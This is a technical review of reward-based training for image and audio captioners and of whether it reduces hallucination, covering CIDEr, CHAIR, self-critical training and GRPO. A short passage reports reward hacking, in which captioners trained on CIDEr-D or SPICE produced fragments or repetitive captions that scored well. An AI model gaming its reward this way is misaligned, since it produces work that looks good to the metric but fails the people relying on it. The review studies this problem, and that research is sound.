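# Sequence-level and outcome-based rewards for multimodal captioning, summarisation and question answering, and whether they reduce hallucination

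## How captioning and answering models are trained, and what counts as hallucination

Vision-language models are neural networks that take an image or a video, usually with a written instruction, and produce text. Audio-language models do the same with sound. People use them to caption photographs, summarise recordings and answer questions about a chart or a scan. Developers first train nearly all of them to imitate text that people or other models have written about the same kind of input. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they write whole outputs of their own and are updated according to the score each output receives. The score may be a caption metric, a prediction of what people would prefer, or a check of the final answer against an answer key. One aim of this stage is to reduce hallucination, meaning content that the image, video or sound does not support.

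Whether rewarding a model for its score reduces hallucination depends a great deal on the metric. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compares two systems' captions for a photograph of a woman on the phone. One system produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", though the photograph shows no bench. The other produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which is accurate. On CIDEr, a standard metric that compares a caption with several human-written ones, the false caption scores 0.87 and the true one 0.54. The false caption also scores higher on the SPICE metric (0.22 against 0.13), while the true one scores slightly higher on METEOR (0.26 against 0.23). A model rewarded for its CIDEr score on this photograph would therefore learn to mention a bench that isn't there.

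### Learning to predict the next word

A captioning model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take an image $x$ and a reference caption made up of the words $w^*_1, \dots, w^*_T$. Token-level likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w^*_t \mid w^*_1, \dots, w^*_{t-1}, x)$$

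Each term is the loss on one reference word, which is 0.69 if the model gives that word a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. Researchers also call the sum the cross-entropy loss, and they call training on it supervised fine-tuning when the examples are curated. The method has barely changed in ten years. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) trained its captioners this way before any reinforcement learning, and the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a document-reading model, uses the same sum with an instruction added to the image as input. This stage still uses far more training text than reinforcement learning does. *LoopVL* (2026) used 16.81 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning and then 6 million for reinforcement learning.

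*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) makes two standard complaints about this loss. One is a mismatch between training and use, which the paper named exposure bias. During training, the model always continues from the reference's words, but in use it continues from its own. Because it was never trained to continue from its own mistakes, one error makes the next more likely. For example, once a captioner has produced "a woman sitting on a", the word "bench" is a good guess in English whatever the photograph shows.

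An early remedy was to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the reference word as the target. Ranzato and colleagues point out that if the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the fifth target is still "walk", so the model learns to repeat itself.

The other complaint is that the loss applies to single words, whereas people judge the finished text. The loss weights every word equally, whether or not the word states a fact. Where the reference has "cell", the loss is the same whether the model favours "mobile" or, equally strongly, a wrong object. Ranzato and colleagues wanted to train on the evaluation metric itself, but such metrics are not differentiable and so cannot simply replace the loss.

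The weighting can be adjusted within word-level training. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) measures how much each caption token depends on the image and reduces the loss on tokens that depend on it little. The weight on the end-of-caption token, however, never falls below 1, because lowering it too far could change caption length. No weighting helps when the reference contains information that is not in the input. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call this source-reference divergence in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. For example, if a caption names a street but the photograph does not show the name, likelihood training teaches the model to give street names it cannot see.

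### Rewards for whole outputs, for results and for steps

A sequence-level reward is one score for a complete output, such as a caption, with no separate scores for individual words. CIDEr, a metric for evaluating captions, becomes a sequence-level reward when a developer trains a model to maximise it.

An outcome-based reward is a sequence-level reward that depends only on the result. For example, a model asked how many cars are in a photograph may produce three sentences of reasoning and then "7". The reward is 1 if the answer key has 7 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. This is also a verifiable reward, because a fixed check computes it without a learned or judging model.

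The alternative is to reward intermediate steps, called process supervision. Most of the early evidence comes from mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) separates errors in the final answer from errors in the reasoning that leads to it. Outcome-based feedback was enough to reduce final-answer errors and needed fewer labels, but reducing reasoning errors required feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models chose among 500 candidate solutions, and the one trained on steps chose better than two trained on outcomes. The model trained only on final-answer checks did worst, which the paper attributes to those checks accepting solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

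With images, a reasoning step can also go wrong because the model misreads the picture, and the model may still reach the right answer by luck. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, note that rewarding only the final answer reinforces these cases along with the sound ones. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) tries to prevent this by training a separate model to check what the answer says about the picture, then penalising the tokens at fault. The drawback is that the checker can be wrong, which an answer key seldom is.

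### Turning a score into an update

Write $r(w)$ for the reward of an output $w$. The aim is to raise the average reward of the outputs the model samples. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\big[(r(w) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w \mid x)\big]$$

The training program samples a caption from the model, scores it and subtracts a baseline $b$ from the score. The update makes the caption more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative. It uses the same log-probability gradient as likelihood training, but treats the model's own caption as the reference and weights it by the difference. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a word-overlap metric or a yes/no check.

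The baseline can be any quantity that does not depend on the sampled caption. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all captions sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}[b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w \mid x)] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_w p_\theta(w \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the noise in the gradient estimate. Without a baseline, and with rewards that are never negative, no update directly lowers the probability of a sampled caption, so learning relies on raising the probability of good captions faster than that of bad ones. Rennie and colleagues used the score of the model's own most likely caption as the baseline and called the result self-critical training.

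This fixes exposure bias, because the model now trains on prefixes it generated itself, and it lets developers train on the measure they care about. But it doesn't identify which word was responsible for the reward, so all twelve words of the bench caption get the same weight, including the eleven that are not "bench". The model also needs likelihood training first. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word captions, and a model that sampled them at random would almost never produce one worth rewarding.

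Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the version that most recent work on images uses. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model. The method that it adapts, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), learns its baseline with a second network about as large as the model. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, scores them all, and gives each one the advantage

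$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The advantage takes the place of $r(w) - b$ and applies to every token of output $i$. (GRPO also limits how far one update can shift a token's probability, by clipping the ratio of new to old.)

Suppose the group is four captions of the woman on the phone, with CIDEr as the reward. The scores of 0.87 and 0.54 are published; the other two captions and their scores are made up. The four scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.209.

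| Caption | Bench mentioned? | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench | yes | 0.87 | 0.27 | 1.29 |
| A woman sitting on a bench with a phone | yes | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| A woman is talking on a cell phone | no | 0.54 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| A lady makes a call | no | 0.30 | −0.30 | −1.44 |

The update makes both false captions more likely and both true ones less likely. GRPO is working as designed, because it ranks outputs against each other by whatever reward they receive, and here the captions that mention the bench receive higher rewards.

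When every output in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the reward, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. This happens on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to groups where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65, but if four are correct, each gets 1.00. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. Group sizes differ widely, with the DeepSeekMath team sampling 64 outputs per question and Zhang and colleagues sampling 5.

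The last piece is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler. Training maximises the reward term minus

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(w \mid x)}\right]$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.01 for Zhang and colleagues). A word to which the trained model gives a probability of 0.8 and the reference model 0.2 adds $\log 4$, about 1.39, to the logarithm. The usual purpose is to stop the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, give a further reason. Their caption reward arrives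 only at the end, whereas the penalty applies at every token, so the model gets some feedback along the way. But the penalty only measures distance from the older model, and if the older model liked to add benches, staying close to it preserves the habit. Some recent recipes leave the penalty out to let the model explore more, among them the one in *AgentMath* (2025).

### What counts as a hallucination

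*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or does not support, whether the input is an image, video or audio. It sorts these claims into four types. An object hallucination adds something that is not there, such as a bench. An attribute hallucination gets a property wrong, such as a colour, a size or the timbre of a sound. A relation hallucination misstates a spatial, temporal or causal relation, for instance by putting a computer mouse to the right of a book when it is to the left. An event hallucination invents an action or puts events in the wrong order.

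Hallucinations about sound need a few distinctions of their own. *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs* (2026) distinguishes between events that never occur in the recording (the caption mentions a dog barking, but there is no bark), real sounds attributed to the wrong source (rain on a roof is described as frying), and real sounds described with the wrong quality. It also has a category for content that comes from common sense instead of the recording, such as birdsong added to any clip that sounds like a park. This category is defined by the cause of the error, so it can overlap with the others.

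Defining hallucination as content the source does not support is stricter than defining it as content that contradicts the source. Ji and colleagues call a contradiction of the source intrinsic hallucination, and a statement that the source can neither confirm nor refute extrinsic hallucination. If a model captions a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and adds that the tower opened in 1889, the addition is factual in their terms, because it agrees with the world, but not faithful, because the photograph does not show it. Some readers would still welcome it. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" for conflicts with the input and for conflicts with world knowledge, so two papers that report hallucination may be measuring different things.

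People can apply the strict definition fairly consistently. Three annotators labelled the claims in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, and their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.89 for images, 0.86 for video and 0.83 for audio. Even so, Yang and colleagues discarded about 24% of the initial samples because the annotators disagreed.

A separate problem is that a model can make a true statement without using the input. In a related example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a captioner described a picture with no fork in it as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". A model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first as the next word, while a model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The captioner apparently added the fork because of word patterns it had learned. If there had been a fork beside the plate, the same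 patterns would have produced a true caption, and checking it against the picture would have found no error.

The test for this is to remove the image and see what changes. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models on six widely used benchmarks with the images and videos removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions explain some of that, but not a second result. The researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on a chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions evidently held many clues to the answers.

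So a correct answer may contain no hallucinated content and still be poorly grounded. Grounding is the degree to which an output depends on the input and is supported by it. The blank-image test measures dependence over many questions, but it gives only weak evidence about a single answer, because a model that would have guessed correctly without the image may still have used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels individual answers by comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and treats the label as a proxy for this reason.

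### How researchers measure it

The older caption metrics compare a caption with human-written references. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) point out in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* that none of these metrics takes the image as input.

- BLEU is the share of the caption's short word sequences that also occur in the references, with a penalty for captions that are too short.
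- METEOR matches single words, counting word stems and synonyms as matches, and gives more weight to how much of the reference the caption covers.
- CIDEr compares word sequences with several references and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset.
- SPICE turns the caption and the references into graphs of objects, attributes and relations, and compares the graphs.
- SPIDEr is an equal mix of SPICE and CIDEr, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, devised as a reward.

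Researchers score audio captions with the same five, as in *ADIFF* (2025), a paper on describing the difference between two recordings.

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, does check captions against what is in the image. It has two forms:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

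The program looks for 80 kinds of everyday object from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and uses a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if COCO's annotators outlined it in the image or a reference caption mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources, because people leave objects out of captions and use "table" for things that COCO does not label as a dining table.

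The four captions in the table above contain nine object mentions (three, three, two and one). Two of the nine are of the bench, so CHAIRi is 2/9, or 22%. Two of the four captions mention it, so CHAIRs is 50%. To serve as a reward, CHAIRi must be calculated for each caption separately, which gives 1/3 for each bench caption and 0 for the others. If 1 − CHAIRi replaces CIDEr as the reward, the four GRPO advantages become −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the update now favours the true captions. However, "A lady makes a call" gets the same advantage as the caption that mentions the phone. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model can lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects. A CHAIR result therefore means little without some measure of recall, the share of the relevant facts that the caption mentions.

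In free-description tests such as CHAIR, the model describes an image and a program or a person checks what it mentions. Yes/no tests ask about one object at a time. The best known is POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about both present and absent objects. Such tests are easy to mark but do not show what a model would mention unprompted. In tests with judged open answers, such as MMHal-Bench, the model answers a free-form question and a judge, usually another language model, rates the answer and decides whether it contains a hallucination.

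Current papers tend to report several of these together. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), which changes how a model picks its words without retraining it, reports results on CHAIR, MMHal-Bench and AMBER, a benchmark with both descriptions and yes/no questions. Its method lowered CHAIRi by 10% to 21% on four models while mostly preserving F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Two rival methods each achieved a lower CHAIRs on one of the models, but lost more F1 or more accuracy on the yes/no questions.

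## 2015 to 2018: training captioners on the metrics used to grade them

In 2015, researchers graded captioners with BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr but trained them only to predict the next word. The policy gradient offered a way to train on these metrics directly, but Ranzato and colleagues could not get training to converge in a reasonable time when they started from an untrained network and used the policy gradient alone.

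MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) replaces the likelihood loss with the reward a few words at a time. The model is first trained with the likelihood loss alone. Then, for captions of length $T$, it keeps that loss on the first $T-\Delta$ words and writes the last $\Delta$ words itself, where $\Delta$ is usually two or three. The finished caption is scored with BLEU, and the policy gradient adjusts the probabilities of the words the model wrote. After several passes through the data, the likelihood part shrinks to $T-2\Delta$ words, and so on until the model writes whole captions. The baseline is a small linear model that predicts the final reward from the network's internal state at each word.

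On COCO, MIXER raised BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, from 27.8 to 29.16. Ranzato and colleagues also trained a model to write news headlines. Compared with likelihood training, rewarding this model with ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's word pairs that the output contains, raised its ROUGE-2 score from 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered its BLEU score from 8.16 to 5.80. Rewarding it with BLEU instead raised BLEU to 9.32. Training on one metric can therefore lower the score on another, even when both count overlapping words.

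### The self-critical update

Rennie and colleagues found that COCO captioners could be trained without MIXER's schedule if likelihood training came first. Their self-critical update can be derived from the policy gradient in four steps.

First, estimate the average over all captions from a single sampled caption $w^s$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx (r(w^s) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s \mid x)$$

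Next, split the caption's log-probability into its words:

$$\log p_\theta(w^s \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(w^s_t \mid w^s_1, \dots, w^s_{t-1}, x)$$

The factor $r(w^s) - b$ multiplies the whole sum, so it is the same for every word.

Then work out what happens at a single position. At position $t$ the network gives each word $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $s_{t,v}$, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities, $p_t(v) = e^{s_{t,v}} / \sum_u e^{s_{t,u}}$. Taking the logarithm for the sampled word and differentiating gives

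$$\frac{\partial \log p_t(w^s_t)}{\partial s_{t,v}} = \mathbf{1}[v = w^s_t] - p_t(v)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v = w^s_t]$ is 1 for the word that the model sampled and 0 for all others.

Last, choose the baseline. Let $\hat w$ be the greedy caption, which takes the most probable word at each position. Its reward depends on the image and the model but not on the sample, so it is a valid baseline. The result is

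$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_{t,v}} \approx \big(r(w^s) - r(\hat w)\big)\big(\mathbf{1}[v = w^s_t] - p_t(v)\big)$$

If the sampled caption beats the greedy one, training raises the raw score of each sampled word and lowers the scores of the alternatives. If it does worse, training does the opposite, and if the two tie, nothing changes. The baseline requires one extra pass through the model but no second network.

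Papers usually multiply CIDEr by 100, so they would report the bench caption's 0.87 as 87. Rennie and colleagues raised their simplest captioner's score from 90.9 to 106.3. The same captioner reached 104.9 with MIXER. Rennie and colleagues' best model with attention, a mechanism that lets the network weight different parts of the image for each word, went from 97.9 to 113.7. On COCO's public leaderboard, four such models combined scored 114.7, against a previous best of 104.9. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the self-critical baseline. Averaged over four random seeds, the attention model scored 110.4 with no baseline, 113.2 with a learned one and 113.8 with the self-critical one.

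Self-critical training became a common second stage after likelihood training, as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes. Researchers later used it for audio captioning as well.

Rennie and colleagues believed that their attention models had also become more accurate. Their example is a photograph of a blue boat beside a building, an odd place for a boat. After likelihood training, the top caption was "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". After self-critical training, it was correct: "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". The average probability per word (a geometric mean) rose from 0.29 to 0.82. But confidence also rose where the caption stayed wrong. For the same photograph, the simplest captioners' top caption changed from "a couple of bikes parked next to each other", at 0.37 per word, to "a statue of a man on a bike with a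 building", at 0.69. These examples are hand-picked, and the paper has no count of false objects.

### Which metric to reward

Rennie and colleagues trained a separate version of their simplest captioner on each of four metrics, then scored every version on all four. One of the metrics, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both the caption and a reference.

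| Trained on | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| CIDEr | 106.3 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 33.2 |

Each metric was highest for the model trained on it. Compared with likelihood training, training on METEOR lowered the other three metrics, whereas training on CIDEr raised all four, so Rennie and colleagues chose CIDEr.

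CIDEr could be gamed too, even in CIDEr-D, a variant with safeguards against gaming. When the calculation ignored the marker that ends a caption, much of the gain in score from training on CIDEr-D came from trivial fragments such as "with a" and "and a". Counting the end marker as a word fixed this. This early case of reward hacking was easy to catch because anyone reading the captions could see that they broke off.

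Liu and colleagues ran into a similar problem with SPICE, which seemed the natural metric to reward because, of those available, it agreed best with people's ratings of captions. Their SPICE-trained model produced long, repetitive captions, including one for a photograph of a fire engine that contained "a bus on the street with a bus on the street". SPICE barely measures grammar, so this kind of rambling lowers the score only slightly.

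Liu and colleagues concluded that a good reward metric must give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those. A metric can pass the usual tests by meeting just the first condition, because those tests use captions from people and ordinary captioners. But training pushes a captioner towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of captions that no one thought to test. SPICE met the first condition but not the second, so Liu and colleagues combined it with CIDEr to keep the captions fluent, and called the result SPIDEr.

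Their training method also tries to work out which words earned the reward. Having sampled a caption, it goes back to each position $t$, takes the caption up to and including a candidate word $w_t$, and lets the model finish the sentence $K$ times. The average reward of the finished captions is the estimated value of that word:

$$Q(w_{1:t-1}, w_t) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r\big(w_{1:t-1},\, w_t,\, w^{(k)}_{t+1:T}\big)$$

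A small network predicts the average value at each position, and the difference between the two replaces $r(w) - b$. Training takes about twice as long as likelihood training. Liu and colleagues found this method much steadier than MIXER, which they had to run ten times with different settings to get its best result.

Liu and colleagues then had people rate captions for 492 randomly chosen COCO test images. The captions came from three versions of one captioner: one with likelihood training only, one rewarded with a weighted mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, and one rewarded with SPIDEr. Three raters judged each caption as "bad", "okay", "good" or "excellent", with the majority deciding. The share of captions rated better than "bad" was 38% for likelihood training alone and higher for both rewarded versions (p = 0.003 for the mix and p < 0.001 for SPIDEr). SPIDEr beat the mix by 4 percentage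 points (p = 0.014), although the mix scored higher on every standard metric, for example 101.3 against 100.0 on CIDEr. In a separate check, raters accepted 87% of human-written captions.

This is good evidence that people can prefer captions from a metric-trained model, but weaker evidence about hallucination. Raters were told to call a caption bad if it contained obviously invented objects, activities or relationships, or if it missed the main subject of the picture, and the published result does not separate the two. No one rated a model trained on CIDEr alone, the reward that most of the field later used.

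### Counting the false objects

Rohrbach and colleagues used CHAIR to measure object hallucination in five captioners. They tested two versions of each, one with likelihood training and one with self-critical training on CIDEr. The captioners differ mainly in how the image reaches the part of the network that writes the caption.

- FC gets one summary of the whole image, at the start.
- LRCN gets such a summary again at every word.
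- Att2In and TopDown use attention over a grid of image regions.
- TopDown-BB uses attention over regions that an object detector proposes.

A sixth captioner, Neural Baby Talk, builds its sentences around detected objects and had only a likelihood-trained version. The last row of the table comes from a model trained differently, as described below. All results are for the Karpathy split of COCO, the standard division of its images into 113,287 for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing.

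| Captioner | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7 → 17.7 | 12.6 → 12.9 |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4 → 14.4 | 11.0 → 10.1 |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8 → 12.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4 → 13.6 | 6.1 → 8.8 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 6.9 |
| Neural Baby Talk | 105.1 (likelihood only) | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Adversarial model | 100.4 → 79.3 | 10.7 → 8.2 | 7.7 → 6.5 |

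TopDown's CIDEr score rose by 9.6 points, and its SPICE and METEOR scores rose slightly. But the share of its captions that mentioned an object absent from the image also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%, or about 260 more captions among 5,000. Hallucination also increased for the other two captioners with attention, while LRCN stayed flat on CHAIRs and FC improved.

With 5,000 images, the standard error of a difference between two of these percentages is roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points, so chance could explain FC's fall of 1.0 but is very unlikely to explain TopDown's rise. Scores also vary with how the model is built. Rohrbach and colleagues built another version of TopDown for a separate experiment on the parts of the network, and it scored 10.8% on CHAIRs instead of 8.4%. Changes of a point or two may therefore reflect details of the set-up as much as the reward.

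Hallucination rates also depend on how the model picks its final caption. Rohrbach and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several promising partial captions at each word instead of only the best one, and the table uses a beam of five. That width gave less hallucination than narrower beams for the likelihood-trained models, but sometimes more for the self-critical ones. Self-critical Att2In scored 12.2% on CHAIRs with a beam of five but 10.8% with a beam of one (greedy decoding), the same as the likelihood-trained Att2In with a beam of five. So Att2In's increase on CHAIRs disappears if each version uses the decoding that suits it. This makes some sense, since self-critical training uses the greedy caption as its baseline and aims to improve on it.

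These results don't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that raters preferred the metric-trained captions. Their captioner received a single summary of the image at the start, much as FC does, and FC is the model that hallucinated slightly less after self-critical training. They also used different rewards, and raters may forgive a doubtful detail in a caption that gets the main subject right.

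### How the update reinforces a false word

The bench example shows how training on CIDEr can do this. The two captions in it came from different systems, but suppose that one model produced both. It samples the caption with the bench, which scores 0.87, and its greedy caption is the faithful one, which scores 0.54. The self-critical factor is

$$r(w^s) - r(\hat w) = 0.87 - 0.54 = 0.33$$

and it applies to all twelve words of the sampled caption, "bench" included.

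The update probably affects "bench" more than most of the true words. Suppose the model gave "bench" a probability of 0.4 at that position, "couch" 0.3, and "phone" 0.95 once it had produced "cell" (made-up probabilities). Before multiplying by the learning rate, the update raises the raw score of "bench" by $0.33 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.20$ and lowers that of "couch" by $0.33 \times 0.3 = 0.10$. It raises the score of "phone" by only $0.33 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.02$. The scores change most for words the model was unsure of, which are often guesses.

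If the model had sampled the faithful caption and its greedy caption had mentioned the bench, the factor would have been −0.33, and training would have made every word of the faithful caption less likely.

The photograph is not a freak case. Rohrbach and colleagues made a version of TopDown that could not name absent objects and compared its captions with the ordinary ones. For a picture of a bed with no cat, "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room" got a CIDEr score of 69.7, and "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it" got 52.5. CIDEr does penalise false objects, since they add word sequences that the references lack, but enough correct wording can outweigh the penalty. Across individual captions, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of hallucination was 0.26 for FC, 0.23 for Att2In and 0.19 for TopDown. That is also the order in which self-critical training made things worse, though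 three captioners are too few to build on. (Adding CHAIR to CIDEr also brought the score somewhat closer to people's ratings.)

Self-critical training gives every word in a caption the same credit, so it may reinforce "bench" because "sitting" raised the score. *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by giving each word its own credit. After each sampled word, the model completes the caption greedily, and the word's credit is the change in CIDEr from the previous completion to the new one. The credits for a whole caption essentially add up to the self-critical factor, but the method divides that total more precisely among the words. It raised CIDEr from 112.7 to 115.1. Gao and colleagues did not measure hallucination, and per-word credit would remove "bench" only if the word itself did not raise CIDEr. If it did, the method would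 reinforce it more accurately than before.

The problem in the example is therefore the reward. As with GRPO, the same algorithm would discourage the bench if 1 − CHAIRi replaced CIDEr. Rohrbach and colleagues' explanation was that CIDEr may not penalise hallucination enough. Every policy-gradient model in their experiment had the same reward, so the results support a claim about self-critical training on CIDEr, but not about reinforcement learning in general. Testing the general claim would require changing only the reward while keeping the captioner and the algorithm fixed. Liu and colleagues did that, but they didn't count false objects.

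The closest contrast in the table is the adversarial model from *Speaking the Same Language* (2017). Its captioner is trained to produce captions that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as human-written. The discriminator receives an image with a set of captions, and it must also reject human captions that belong to another photograph, so it cannot rely on style alone. The adversarial model's CIDEr score was a fifth lower than the ordinary model's (79.3 against 100.4), but its CHAIRs was also lower (8.2% against 10.7%). Human judges saw little difference in quality, preferring the adversarial caption for 36.9% of 482 images and the ordinary one for 34.8%. The adversarial model's metric scores were probably low because it used about twice as many different words as the ordinary model and so matched the references less often.

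Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that the discriminator penalises invented objects because they mark a caption as machine-made. The result shows that a training signal on whole captions need not increase hallucination. However, the captioner was trained through a differentiable approximation to sampling (Gumbel-Softmax) rather than a policy gradient, so this is not a clean test of reinforcement learning. CHAIR also doesn't measure whether the model mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the image.

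### The same comparison on newer captioners

Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, repeated the comparison with two captioners and no beam search, so beam search cannot explain their results. After self-critical training, CHAIRs rose from 10.1% to 11.9% for UpDown, which has the same design as TopDown-BB. For AoA, a newer transformer-based model, CHAIRs rose from 9.1% to 9.6%, while CHAIRi fell from 6.2% to 6.1%. Biten and colleagues concluded that self-critical training makes models hallucinate more, which fits the UpDown results, but the evidence from AoA is weak.

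Their other results complicate the conclusion further. They also gave each captioner a list of the objects that a detector had found in the image. With this list, UpDown hallucinated less after self-critical training (6.4% to 5.9%), even though the reward was still CIDEr. With a perfectly accurate list, the fall was larger (4.5% to 3.5%). Plausibly, a model with good information about what is in the picture can raise its score by naming real objects, so it has less to gain from guessing. But with the detector's list, AoA's CHAIRs rose from 7.1% to 7.8% after self-critical training.

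Dai and colleagues made the comparison with larger models pretrained on millions of image–text pairs. They also tested two of these models, VinVL Base and OFA Large, on NoCaps, a set of photographs with many kinds of object that COCO's captions do not cover.

| Source | Captioner | Test images | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biten and colleagues | UpDown | COCO | 108.4 → 121.5 | 10.1 → 11.9 |
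| | UpDown with object list | COCO | 112.7 → 124.7 | 6.4 → 5.9 |
| | AoA | COCO | 111.0 → 127.2 | 9.1 → 9.6 |
| | AoA with object list | COCO | 110.0 → 119.6 | 7.1 → 7.8 |
| Dai and colleagues | OSCAR Base | COCO | 117.6 → 134.2 | 13.0 → 13.5 |
| | VinVL Base | COCO | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0 → 10.9 |
| | VinVL Large | COCO | 130.8 → 140.9 | 10.5 → 10.6 |
| | OFA Large | COCO | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9 → 8.1 |
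| | VinVL Base | NoCaps, unfamiliar objects | 83.1 → 87.5 | 21.2 → 32.1 |
| | OFA Large | NoCaps, unfamiliar objects | 103.2 → 113.1 | 10.2 → 12.4 |

On COCO, self-critical training no longer increased hallucination much, and OFA Large hallucinated less after it. The increase was clear on images of unfamiliar objects, where VinVL Base mentioned an absent object in about a fifth of its captions before self-critical training and almost a third afterwards. OFA Large also got worse on these images. For a photograph of a green rubbish bin with a face on it, VinVL Base first produced "A green waste container with a face painted on it". After self-critical training, it described the face as "a picture of a dog". Dai and colleagues think the reward leads models to include more detail, which is most often wrong for the objects they recognise least well. CIDEr scores did not reveal the problem, since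 they rose in every row of the table.

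## From 2017: rewards that compare the caption with the image

CIDEr can score a false caption above a true one, so from 2017 researchers tried to fix the reward in two ways. Some still used the reference captions but added a check on the generated caption's meaning. Others scored the caption against the image, which also let them train on images without captions.

### Penalising captions that do not follow from the references

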